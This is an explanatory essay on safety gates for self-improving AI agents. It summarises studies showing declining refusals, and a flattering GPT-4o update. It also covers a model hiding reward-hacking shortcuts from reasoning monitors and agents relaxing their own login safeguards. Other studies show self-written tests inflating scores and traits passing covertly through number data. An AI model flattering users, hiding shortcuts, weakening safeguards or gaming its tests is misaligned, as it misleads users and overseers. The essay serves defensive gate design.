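Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied what happens to safety when systems improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Their workflow experiment is the closest to an ordinary promotion gate. A search procedure called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging calls to a fixed language model to solve more programming problems. The researchers then asked the workflow with the best test score to write harmful code.

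The original workflow refused 36.3% of these requests, and the improved one refused 5.6%. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow, which had no parts that looked dangerous, made three independent attempts at each problem and tended to choose the most detailed one. For one malicious request, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. The workflow had been selected for its task score, which did not show the increase in harmful code.

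A minimum refusal rate of 95% would have rejected the original workflow too, and a team whose existing workflow fails the test may be tempted to lower the minimum. Comparing the refusal rate with the original workflow's would have caught the drop.

Accumulated memory also made a coding agent less safe. The agent, based on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, so a company that tested only the language model would have missed the decline. Safety tests have to cover the whole system, including its notes.

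An agent can lose its safety suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent after every ten. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, so the score rewarded the harmful behaviour. The agent then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Models that trained themselves on coding problems they had written lost safety more gradually, over 200 training steps. A company that tests only every tenth successor could miss a sudden collapse for several promotions.

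Simple repairs recovered only part of the loss. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's selection step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Stronger repairs might work better, but these results are a reason to keep the incumbent rather than promote an unsafe candidate and patch it later.

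*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measured task completion and safety on the same tasks. The researchers built a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. One copy did a series of ordinary tasks and could rewrite its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback on whether it had completed them. The other copy couldn't change itself. Both then attempted further tasks that they could complete without doing harm. The researchers used three language models, let each change only one of the three parts at a time, and ran 80 tests on each of the nine combinations.

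Self-improvement raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the self-improving assistants failed 316 of the 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the unchanged ones failed none. Completion rose in eight of the nine combinations, so a gate based only on completion would have promoted those eight. It would have flagged only the ninth, where changes to the assistant's tools lowered completion by 12.5 points.

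The contrast between 316 failures and none exaggerates the effect. Das and colleagues started with tests that the unchanged assistant passed, then rewrote them up to five times to find tests that only the self-improving assistant would fail. Across all the versions they tried, the self-improving assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). The difference is still clear, but it is 8 percentage points rather than 44. Because all these tests came from a search for failures, the figures don't estimate how often an assistant would do harm in ordinary use.

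Changes to tools caused failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. One assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Such a tool is convenient while the user is the only reader, but it exposes private records once the assistant uses it to write to someone else.

For one of the language models, Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning before the answer goes out. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. Its success rate was about 90% for changes to instructions or memory but only 55% for changes to tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code. A company that relies on such a monitor therefore has to inspect new tools separately.

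### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Notes, instructions and tools are all things that a reviewer can read. When the successor is a newly trained model, the harmful influence may be in training data that looks entirely innocent. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

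1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They train another model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model names cats more often after training only on numbers. This preference is harmless, but *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) notes that misalignment can also spread through number sequences.

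Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation assumes that both models start from the same weights. A simplified version shows why the content of the data may not matter. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's be θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that produces the trait. On any input, the two outputs differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

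Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whether the input concerns cats or numbers. In the cat experiment, the trait comes from a prompt rather than a change in the weights. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that a prompt acts much like a vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector.

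Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Cloud and colleagues found it only when teacher and student shared a base model, and Nief and colleagues found it fragile even then. Nief and colleagues mostly trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a number called its rank. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. Training on data from a wolf-loving teacher raised this to 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

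By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that the teacher and student need not share starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture, and that the effect does not depend on LoRA. Different set-ups may explain part of the conflict, since some of the students in this work learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, which carry more information than a list of sampled numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent when both models come from the same base model, but can also occur between models with different bases when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

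Transfer is most likely when an incumbent writes training data for a successor built on the same base model. Filtering the data for harmful content is then not enough, so the company has to test the trained successor. The results also depend on the test conditions. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, so a safety test that left out the prompt would have missed most of the change.

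### How many clean tests rule out a rare harm

Even a test that measures the right property may include too few trials. If a candidate does harm in each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the rate of harm is about 0.3%, or one in 330 uses. A candidate that does harm once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing such a test without a failure. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000.

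Whether a rate of harmful conversations is acceptable depends on how many people use the system. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in spring 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of 0.3% would mean 1.5 million harmful conversations a week, and 1 in 100,000 would still mean 5,000.

Short questions are cheap enough to run 300,000 times, but long agent tasks are not. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of about $350 for 60 coding tasks, 300,000 tasks would cost about $1.75 million for each candidate. The incumbent's clean record does not show that a new candidate is safe, because the change between them may have introduced the harm.

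The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent, as the tasks in a sign test must be. Slightly rewording each of 300 questions a thousand times would not produce independent trials. Single questions cannot reveal harms that develop over weeks of conversation, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Testing for a harm takes far fewer trials if we know where it can occur. Suppose that an assistant can give a dangerous drug dose only in conversations about medicine, and that these make up 1% of its use. Then 3,000 trials on medical conversations with no dangerous dose put the rate there below 0.1%, and the overall rate below 1 in 100,000. This is a hundredth of the trials needed if we tested on all kinds of conversations, but the overall figure is wrong if dangerous doses also turn up elsewhere, for example in conversations about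 pets.

A deliberate search for failures, like the one in SEABench, can show in a few trials that a harm exists, but it can't show how common it is. Testing against a list of known attacks has the same limitation. Soni's system blocked all 432 attacks in one test. If these had been a random sample of future attacks, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.7%, but attackers choose whatever works. It seems best to search for failures first, reject the candidate if the search finds a serious one, and then use random trials from realistic use to bound the rate of any remaining failures.

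### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. No launch test measured sycophancy, so more trials would not have stopped the update.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's launch process, which included automated evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, safety evaluations, hands-on tests by experts, and a trial with a small group of users. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress, and the process included no test for sycophancy.

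The automated results generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Their approval was poor evidence about sycophancy, since people often enjoy agreement even when it is bad for them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed this unease against the good results and launched the model. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

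The cause resembles the weighted score that let candidate A through. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so a developer that merges many small improvements into one model has to repeat its safety tests on the merged model.

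OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trial looks good. A fixed threshold is meant to prevent people from bending launch decisions, and this policy keeps most of that benefit as long as impressions can only block a candidate that passed, not approve one that failed. The drawback is that a good update will sometimes be delayed because a tester feels vaguely uneasy about it.

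### When the warning signs disappear

GPT-4o went wrong because nobody measured the problem. A test can also stop working because training removes the sign it is meant to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. This happened in a small run that did not contribute to any production model.

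Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the same period.

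If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A gate that searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement even though the model was getting worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, though both runs were small.

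Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same concern applies to monitors like the one in SEABench, which work only while the reasoning shows what the model intends to do. A gate that rejects candidates for what they write creates a milder form of the same pressure, because candidates that take shortcuts without mentioning them are more likely to survive over many rounds. It is safer to promote candidates based on their solutions and use their reasoning only to investigate why they behaved as they did.

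## Keeping safeguards intact over many generations

Safety can decline over many generations even if every candidate passes the gate, because each test covers only one step and small losses add up. Suppose the office agent passes 196 of its 200 safety tests, or 98%. Because scores vary a little between runs, the company tolerates a loss of one percentage point. If it compares each candidate with the latest incumbent, the score can fall by a point with each promotion, reaching 88% after ten. If it always compares candidates with the original agent, no candidate scoring below 97% can pass.

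Statisticians call this kind of requirement non-inferiority. The test has to show that the candidate is worse by no more than a fixed margin. Drug regulators call the resulting drift bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, describes how one trial finds drug B non-inferior to drug A and another finds drug C non-inferior to drug B, but nobody checks how much of A's original advantage over a placebo remains. The article recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo trials.

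### Drift in medical software

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in frequently updated diagnostic software. They tracked sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. To pass, an update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

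In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures took turns. Each update looks like a tolerable trade, but after two of them both measures are 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the average sensitivity at the end of 50 runs (specificity was almost the same):

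| Rule | Proposals that slowly got worse | Proposals that improved, then fell and rose |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the latest version let the software lose about seven points in the first simulation. Comparing with the first version prevented most of that loss, but it did badly in the second simulation because it didn't protect later gains. The software there started at about 70%, so even after it had improved, a much worse update could still beat the starting point and pass.

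The last rule requires an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far, which protects later gains as well. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. However, it slows progress. When every proposal was a real improvement of four points on both measures, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% when updates only had to match the latest version.

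The rule also depends on the patients staying much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the software averaged 69% under this rule and 71% with no updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such tests control the error rate only while the distribution of the data stays constant. Feng and colleagues add that comparing with every approved version cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and let the gate handle the updates in between.

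American law already requires comparison with a fixed earlier version in one situation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a device together with a plan for changing it, so that the maker doesn't have to apply again for each change. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will test them and what their impact will be, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). If a maker seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to one with such a plan, the FDA has to compare the new device with the version authorised before any changes under the plan. A changed version can become the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. Soni's release gate, with its fixed safety requirements, applies a similar rule to AI agents.

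### Safeguards that hide each other's loss

Comparing each version with a fixed ancestor detects a lost safeguard only if the loss changes the test results. Suppose two of the office agent's rules each prevent it from revealing bank details. If an edit deletes one, the agent passes as many tests as the original did, because the other rule still protects those details. The agent is still safe, but it now depends on a single rule.

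So, Liu and Long call the repeated loss of such spare protection masked erosion, and they measured it in *Masked Erosion*. In their main environment, an agent uses apps such as Amazon and Gmail on a user's behalf and has notes containing login details. In the harm tests, the note for the app it needs contains another user's working login, which the task never requires. An automatic audit counts it as misuse if the agent goes on to act with that login. The starting harness had four safeguards, and the researchers measured misuse for all 16 combinations of them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model, each safeguard alone gave these results:

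| Only safeguard in the harness | What it does | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Owner label | Puts the owner's name on every note | 0% |
| Match rule | Allows a login from the notes only if it matches the user's own | 0.8% |
| General rule | Tells the agent to use only the user's logins | 16.7% |
| Account check | Tells the agent to check whose account it is in after logging in | 41.7% |
| None | | 69.2% |

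So and colleagues call a set of safeguards protected if the misuse rate is at most 5%. The safeguard margin of a protected set *T* is the smallest number of deletions that would end this protection:

*m*(*T*) = min |*T* \ *T*′| over all subsets *T*′ of *T* with *h*(*T*′) > 5%

Here *h* is the misuse rate, and *T* \ *T*′ is the set of deleted safeguards. The full harness has a margin of two. It stays protected without any one safeguard, but without both the owner label and the match rule the misuse rate is 5.8%. (That is barely over the limit, and an audit that doesn't count the account check itself as misuse gives a margin of three. The conclusions are the same either way.)

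A masked deletion removes a safeguard while others still protect the harness and hide the effect. In the experiments, such deletions caused new misuse in about 1.6% of harm tests. The gates usually compared candidate and incumbent on 40 tasks, about four of which were harm tests, and four tests have only a 6% chance of revealing a 1.6% rate. An 80% chance of detecting a 0.8% rate would require about 200 harm tests. Even a perfect measurement of the candidate's misuse would not reveal its safety margin, which depends on what would happen if something else failed.

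The study ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules, which ranged from "keep if better" and the sign test to gates that also tested for harm or restored any safety text the proposer had changed. In 393 of the loops, the experimenters proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in each generation, usually for eight generations, and recorded whether the gate accepted each deletion. In the other 18, a language model freely rewrote the harness to make it cheaper to run.

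### Deletions that pass by luck and deletions that pay

A gate that sees no new harm decides on task success. Let *g* be the true gain in success from deleting a safeguard, *n* the number of tasks in the batch, and σ the standard deviation of the task-by-task difference between candidate and incumbent. The size of the gain relative to the noise is

*z* = *g*√*n* / σ

The "keep if better" rule accepts the deletion with a probability of about Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sign test at 5% accepts it with a probability of about Φ(*z* − 1.645). If the deletion has no effect on the score, *z* is 0 and the probabilities are 50% (less if ties are common) and 5%. If *z* is 3, they are above 99% and about 91%. A significance test stops most deletions that would pass by luck, but not those that really raise the score.

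In the login environment, deleting a safeguard had almost no effect on success. "Keep if better" still accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. Five of its six loops lost their protection, and four of those ended with no safeguards. The apparent gains were mostly noise, since the final harnesses solved 36% of new tasks, compared with 40% for the original. The sign test accepted 4% of proposed deletions, and none of its six loops lost protection within eight generations. But in a simulation based on the measured rates, the risk of losing protection under the sign test rose from 0.3% after 8 generations to 19% after 64 and 77% after 200.

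In the second environment, a simulated operations service, the agent deletes old cache and lock entries. One safeguard tells it to ask an entry's owner first. For DeepSeek, this was the only rule that gave enough protection by itself. So and colleagues controlled its cost by making the owner fail to reply on some tasks, which the agent then couldn't finish. They ran six loops with the sign test in each setting and counted how many lost their protection:

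| Success lost to asking first | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | | 0 of 6 | |
| 3 points | | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8 points | | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15 points | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | |
| 32 points | | 4 of 6 | |

The difference between 20 and 40 tasks comes from the sign test. A deletion that breaks no tasks passes once the batch contains five tasks that only the candidate solves, because the chance of five heads in a row is 3%. When asking first lowers the score by 15 points, a batch of 20 contains three such tasks on average and reaches five about 17% of the time, while a batch of 40 contains six on average and reaches five about 74% of the time. The 20-task loops were also somewhat lucky, since a simulation fixed before the runs predicted that about two of the six would lose protection.

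The gate made no statistical error in these loops, because the deletion really did raise task success, and a larger batch provided enough evidence to show it. Adding tasks is the usual remedy for false promotions, but here it let the gate accept the removal of safeguards that reduced task success by smaller amounts. The 120-task result is less precise than the others because those batches drew repeatedly from only 60 ordinary and 60 harm tasks. If each task had counted once, four of the ten accepted deletions would have failed.

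When a language model rewrote the harness freely, it usually made a check optional and seldom deleted a whole safeguard. Under one rewrite, the agent had to check the account only if it was unsure who owned the note, although the check exists for cases where the agent is sure but wrong. When this version was the only safeguard, it allowed misuse in 63% of runs, compared with 38% for the original wording. The gates accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points, so accepting them was reasonable if only success counted.

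### The same harness with a weaker model

Losing safety margin does no harm as long as the remaining safeguards work, but they may stop working when the company changes the underlying model. One gate in the study rejected any candidate that misused a login in a harm test where the incumbent had not. In one loop, this gate accepted three deletions in a row, which left only one of the four original safeguards, the match rule. The final harness misused logins in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek, but in 57.5% (23 of 40) with the weaker Qwen3-30B. The original harness had no misuse with Qwen3-30B.

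Safeguards that can replace each other for one model may not do so for another. For DeepSeek, the match rule could replace the owner label, but Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the label. In tests of the final harnesses with Qwen3-30B, misuse occurred in 2 of 200 runs with the label and at least one other safeguard, 9 of 40 with the label alone, and 89 of 200 without the label.

The 57.5% figure is for a rather extreme change, since Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks and no company would choose it for this job. With two stronger models, the harness that kept only the match rule had misuse in at most 5% of runs. A company that only upgrades its model faces less risk, but some companies send easy requests to a cheaper model and may reuse the same harness without retesting it.

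An optimiser can also cause this problem without removing anything. So and colleagues ran the prompt optimiser GEPA three times with task success as its only goal. All three final harnesses kept the login rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had rewritten the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules and never misused the details. Qwen3-30B misused them in 2 and 5 of 40 runs with the two harnesses, compared with 0 of 80 with the original. These numbers are small, but they show that counting the surviving safeguards is not enough.

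### What the remedies protect and cost

The table compares five gates in the login environment, with DeepSeek as the agent's model and six loops each. The last two columns show how the final harnesses did on new tasks:

| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
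| The same, with about 4 harm tests | 1 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| The same, with 120 harm tests | 0 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| The same, with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Sign test | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

A large harm audit kept every harness safe with the current model, but most of the safety margin still disappeared. The sign test did best because deleting a safeguard never brought much benefit here, but it also rejects most small improvements. It would be the wrong choice where deleting a safeguard brings a large benefit, as the operations service showed.

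An ablation audit tests the harness with each safeguard removed in turn. Suppose the harness has only two safeguards left, the owner label and the match rule. Misuse is 0.8% without the label and 0% without the match rule, so the harness passes. If the proposer then deletes the label, the audit tests the candidate without the match rule, its last safeguard. Misuse rises to 69%, and the gate rejects the deletion. Each removal took 30 harm tests, so the total number of tests was similar to that of the 120-test audit.

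In the study's audit, a removal could pass with at most one case of misuse in only 30 tests, which would happen 18% of the time even if the true rate were 10%. The audit also treats each safeguard as either present or absent, so it let the proposer weaken the match rule in all three of its free-rewriting loops. It can also keep safeguards that greatly reduce performance on ordinary tasks. On a version of the operations service with a tight limit on the agent's steps, it kept every loop protected, but the final harnesses solved 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 100% under "keep if better".

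Freezing the safety text reduced task success less there. When the gate restored only the rule about asking first, all six loops stayed protected and solved 95% of tasks, because the proposer could still delete the surrounding rules that lowered task success. In the free-rewriting loops, freezing all the labelled safety text gave the highest task success of any gate, 72.5%, with no misuse under DeepSeek and 1.9% under Qwen3-30B. However, the company has to know which text matters, and one frozen harness gained a new tip elsewhere that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". The code that saves changes should also enforce the freeze, because *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) found that such a check blocked every attempt to change protected settings, while written prohibitions blocked only some.

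Running a new audit after a model change deals most directly with the weaker-model problem, and it can take few tests when failures are frequent. At a misuse rate of 57.5%, five harm tests have a 99% chance of catching at least one case. At 5%, the rate for one of GEPA's harnesses, a 95% chance takes about 59 tests. An audit only detects the damage, so the company also has to keep the old safeguards so that it can restore them. It could instead run the ablation audit with the weaker model during the loop. When So and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-30B, the gate accepted no deletions, so the harness stayed safe but kept every safeguard, useful or not.

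The study provides little evidence of how often erosion happens in deployed systems, because it covers only two environments, each with one kind of harm and four written safeguards. Most of its loops also proposed a deletion in every generation, which an ordinary proposer would not do. A written safeguard matters only if the model needs it, and strong models avoid some harms without being told. When the researchers removed a rule about asking customers for confirmation from a separate retail test, DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger, because a simulator fixed in advance predicted roughly where protection would fail as the cost and the batch size changed. The study's registered predictions had a mixed record overall, with 113 of 177 holding.

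### Changes that are unsafe only together

Two masked deletions can each be safe alone but expose an agent when an optimiser makes both. Additions can also be safe separately and unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which members of an authorised group may use any bank account the agent knows about. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a company account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless by itself, but together they give Bob access to the account.

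To look for such cases, they let established methods improve an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, with Qwen3-32B as the model and no attacker involved. They then tested pairs of updates to different parts in four versions of the harness: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A pair counted only if the first three versions were safe and each update alone still let the agent do its job. They found 43 pairs that were unsafe together:

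| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Failures left after retesting the whole harness | Failures left with the new monitor | Failures left when checking every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14%) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 5 | 1 | 0 |

They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though each update and each pair was safe, so a gate that tested all pairs would have missed them.

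The percentages are not estimates of how common the problem is. The AgentDojo pairs came from 60 versions of one request for a refund calculation, combined with just eleven updates, so many of the 22 failures may have the same cause. The 1.5% comes from a wider range of tasks, but the researchers chose which powerful tool to add to each agent. Still, the results show that approving each update separately is not enough.

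A gate that tests the whole candidate can catch this failure, because the second update is tested in a harness that already contains the first, but only if at least one test task involves both updates. If no task involves both Bob and the new account, the gate does not detect the failure. This is why retesting the whole harness still missed some failures.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If memory, prompts and tools each hold *n* items, there are 3*n*² + *n*³ ways to combine one item from each of two or all three of them. That is 1,300 combinations for ten items each and 132,500 for fifty. With fifty items each, one new item adds 2,600 combinations to test.

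Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore check combinations while the agent is working. Their monitor keeps a map of items that could affect each other. When a decision involves every item in a mapped group, the monitor checks the action before the agent carries it out. It checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. Task success was about the same. The monitor can miss combinations that aren't on its map, which a small language model helps to select. It also has to keep running for as long as the agent is in use, because two updates that passed the gate months apart may first be used together in a task that no one thought to test.

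## When an AI writes the test or recognises it

Suppose the invoice company lets its proposer write the tests as well as the program. The proposer wrongly assumes that the amount due is always the last number on the page. It writes a program that reads the last number, then writes 50 sample invoices that all end with the amount due. The program gets all 50 right, but it fails on many real invoices, where the last number is a telephone number. The proposer hasn't cheated, but the test can't reveal the program's mistake because both rest on the same wrong assumption.

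A test result is evidence only if a worse candidate would probably have produced a worse result. A test may not meet this condition if the AI proposing the candidate wrote it, or if people wrote it but the model recognises it and behaves differently.

### Agents that write their own tests

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far self-assigned scores can differ from real performance. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both its program and the tests that scored it. The researchers then ran the final programs in hidden games under slightly different conditions, such as controls that sometimes repeat the last action.

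All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest scored no points, while its own tests gave it a perfect score. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that lost 21–0, which is hardly worse than random play. The models also couldn't know about the changed conditions, so part of the gap between self-scores and actual performance would exist even with honest, careful tests.

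Some models found a good program and then replaced it with a worse one. In one run of the game Breakout, the hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the pass rate on the model's own tests stayed near 100%. Rules about the tests didn't reliably help. One rule allowed the model to strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and another required the program to beat a trivial baseline. For four of six models, both rules led to lower Breakout scores than no rule.

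Guo and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, lets the model keep its own tests for debugging but bases the decision on a fixed, hidden audit. If the incumbent scores *b* on the audit and the candidate scores *c*, the system accepts the candidate when

*c* ≥ *b* − max(δ, ρ|*b*|)

where δ and ρ set how much apparent loss the gate tolerates as noise. The model learns only whether the candidate passed. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests.

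SEAL raised the average Breakout score for all six models, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0, but these runs did not control the number of proposals. In a smaller comparison that did, the final score averaged 7.7 with no gate and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the model's own tests and kept the old version whenever a candidate failed them averaged 13.9. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from being able to reject candidates, even on the model's own tests. The hidden audit can also be wrong. In one run, it accepted a candidate whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 while its real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

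Guo and colleagues also prove a limit for any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, and β the chance of accepting one that is worse. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV (total variation distance) measures how different the visible evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Suppose worse candidates do almost as well on self-written tests, so that TV is 0.2. A gate that wrongly rejects 10% of sound candidates must then wrongly accept at least 70% of worse ones, however cleverly it weighs the evidence. The same inequality holds for an outside test, which helps only if worse candidates score differently on it.

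### Evaluators that improve with the agents

A test that is fixed and kept out of the agent's reach still becomes less useful over time, as SWE-bench Verified did. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes improving the evaluators alongside the agents. In the paper's long searches with a fixed evaluation, progress stalled once the candidates were strong, because they all looked about equally good. Some tasks, such as writing a research paper, have no automatic test.

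If the grading standard keeps changing, a higher score may not mean a better agent. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) divides the search into epochs. During an epoch, one frozen AI evaluator grades every agent, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers with known acceptance decisions. When the epoch ends, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on the anchor is higher than the current evaluator's.

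The cautious estimate is a low percentile of the range of accuracies that fit the results. Suppose the current evaluator has judged 80 of 100 anchor examples correctly and a rival has judged 17 of 20 correctly. The rival has the higher raw accuracy (85% to 80%), but its 5th-percentile estimate is about 67%, compared with about 73% for the current evaluator, so the current evaluator stays.

After replacing an evaluator, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. When Iacob and colleagues kept those scores in a control experiment, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents. Because erasing scores means grading some agents again, replacements become rarer as the run goes on. If the evaluator can be replaced only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, the total regrading is at most twice the number of evaluations in the run.

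On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the RQGM's best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. The RQGM's evolving evaluator was a code reviewer that supplemented the benchmark's own tests, so the result supports adding an AI reviewer to a sound test, but not replacing the test with one.

The evidence is harder to interpret where no such test exists. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best co-evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% of the baseline writer's. One of the reviewers came from the RQGM itself, but without it the rates would still be about 44% and 26%. The reviewers hardly agree on what a good paper is, since their acceptance rates for the same writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%. The writers clearly got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but their papers may or may not have improved. In mathematics, the best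 co-evolved prover had a higher average mark than a hand-built one (4.33 compared with 4.07 out of 7) but earned full marks less often (48.3% compared with 55.0%).

The evolving evaluators also helped to correct a known bias towards AI-written papers, which some AI reviewers accepted up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done badly on the anchor, so the search produced one that was about equally strict with both kinds of paper.

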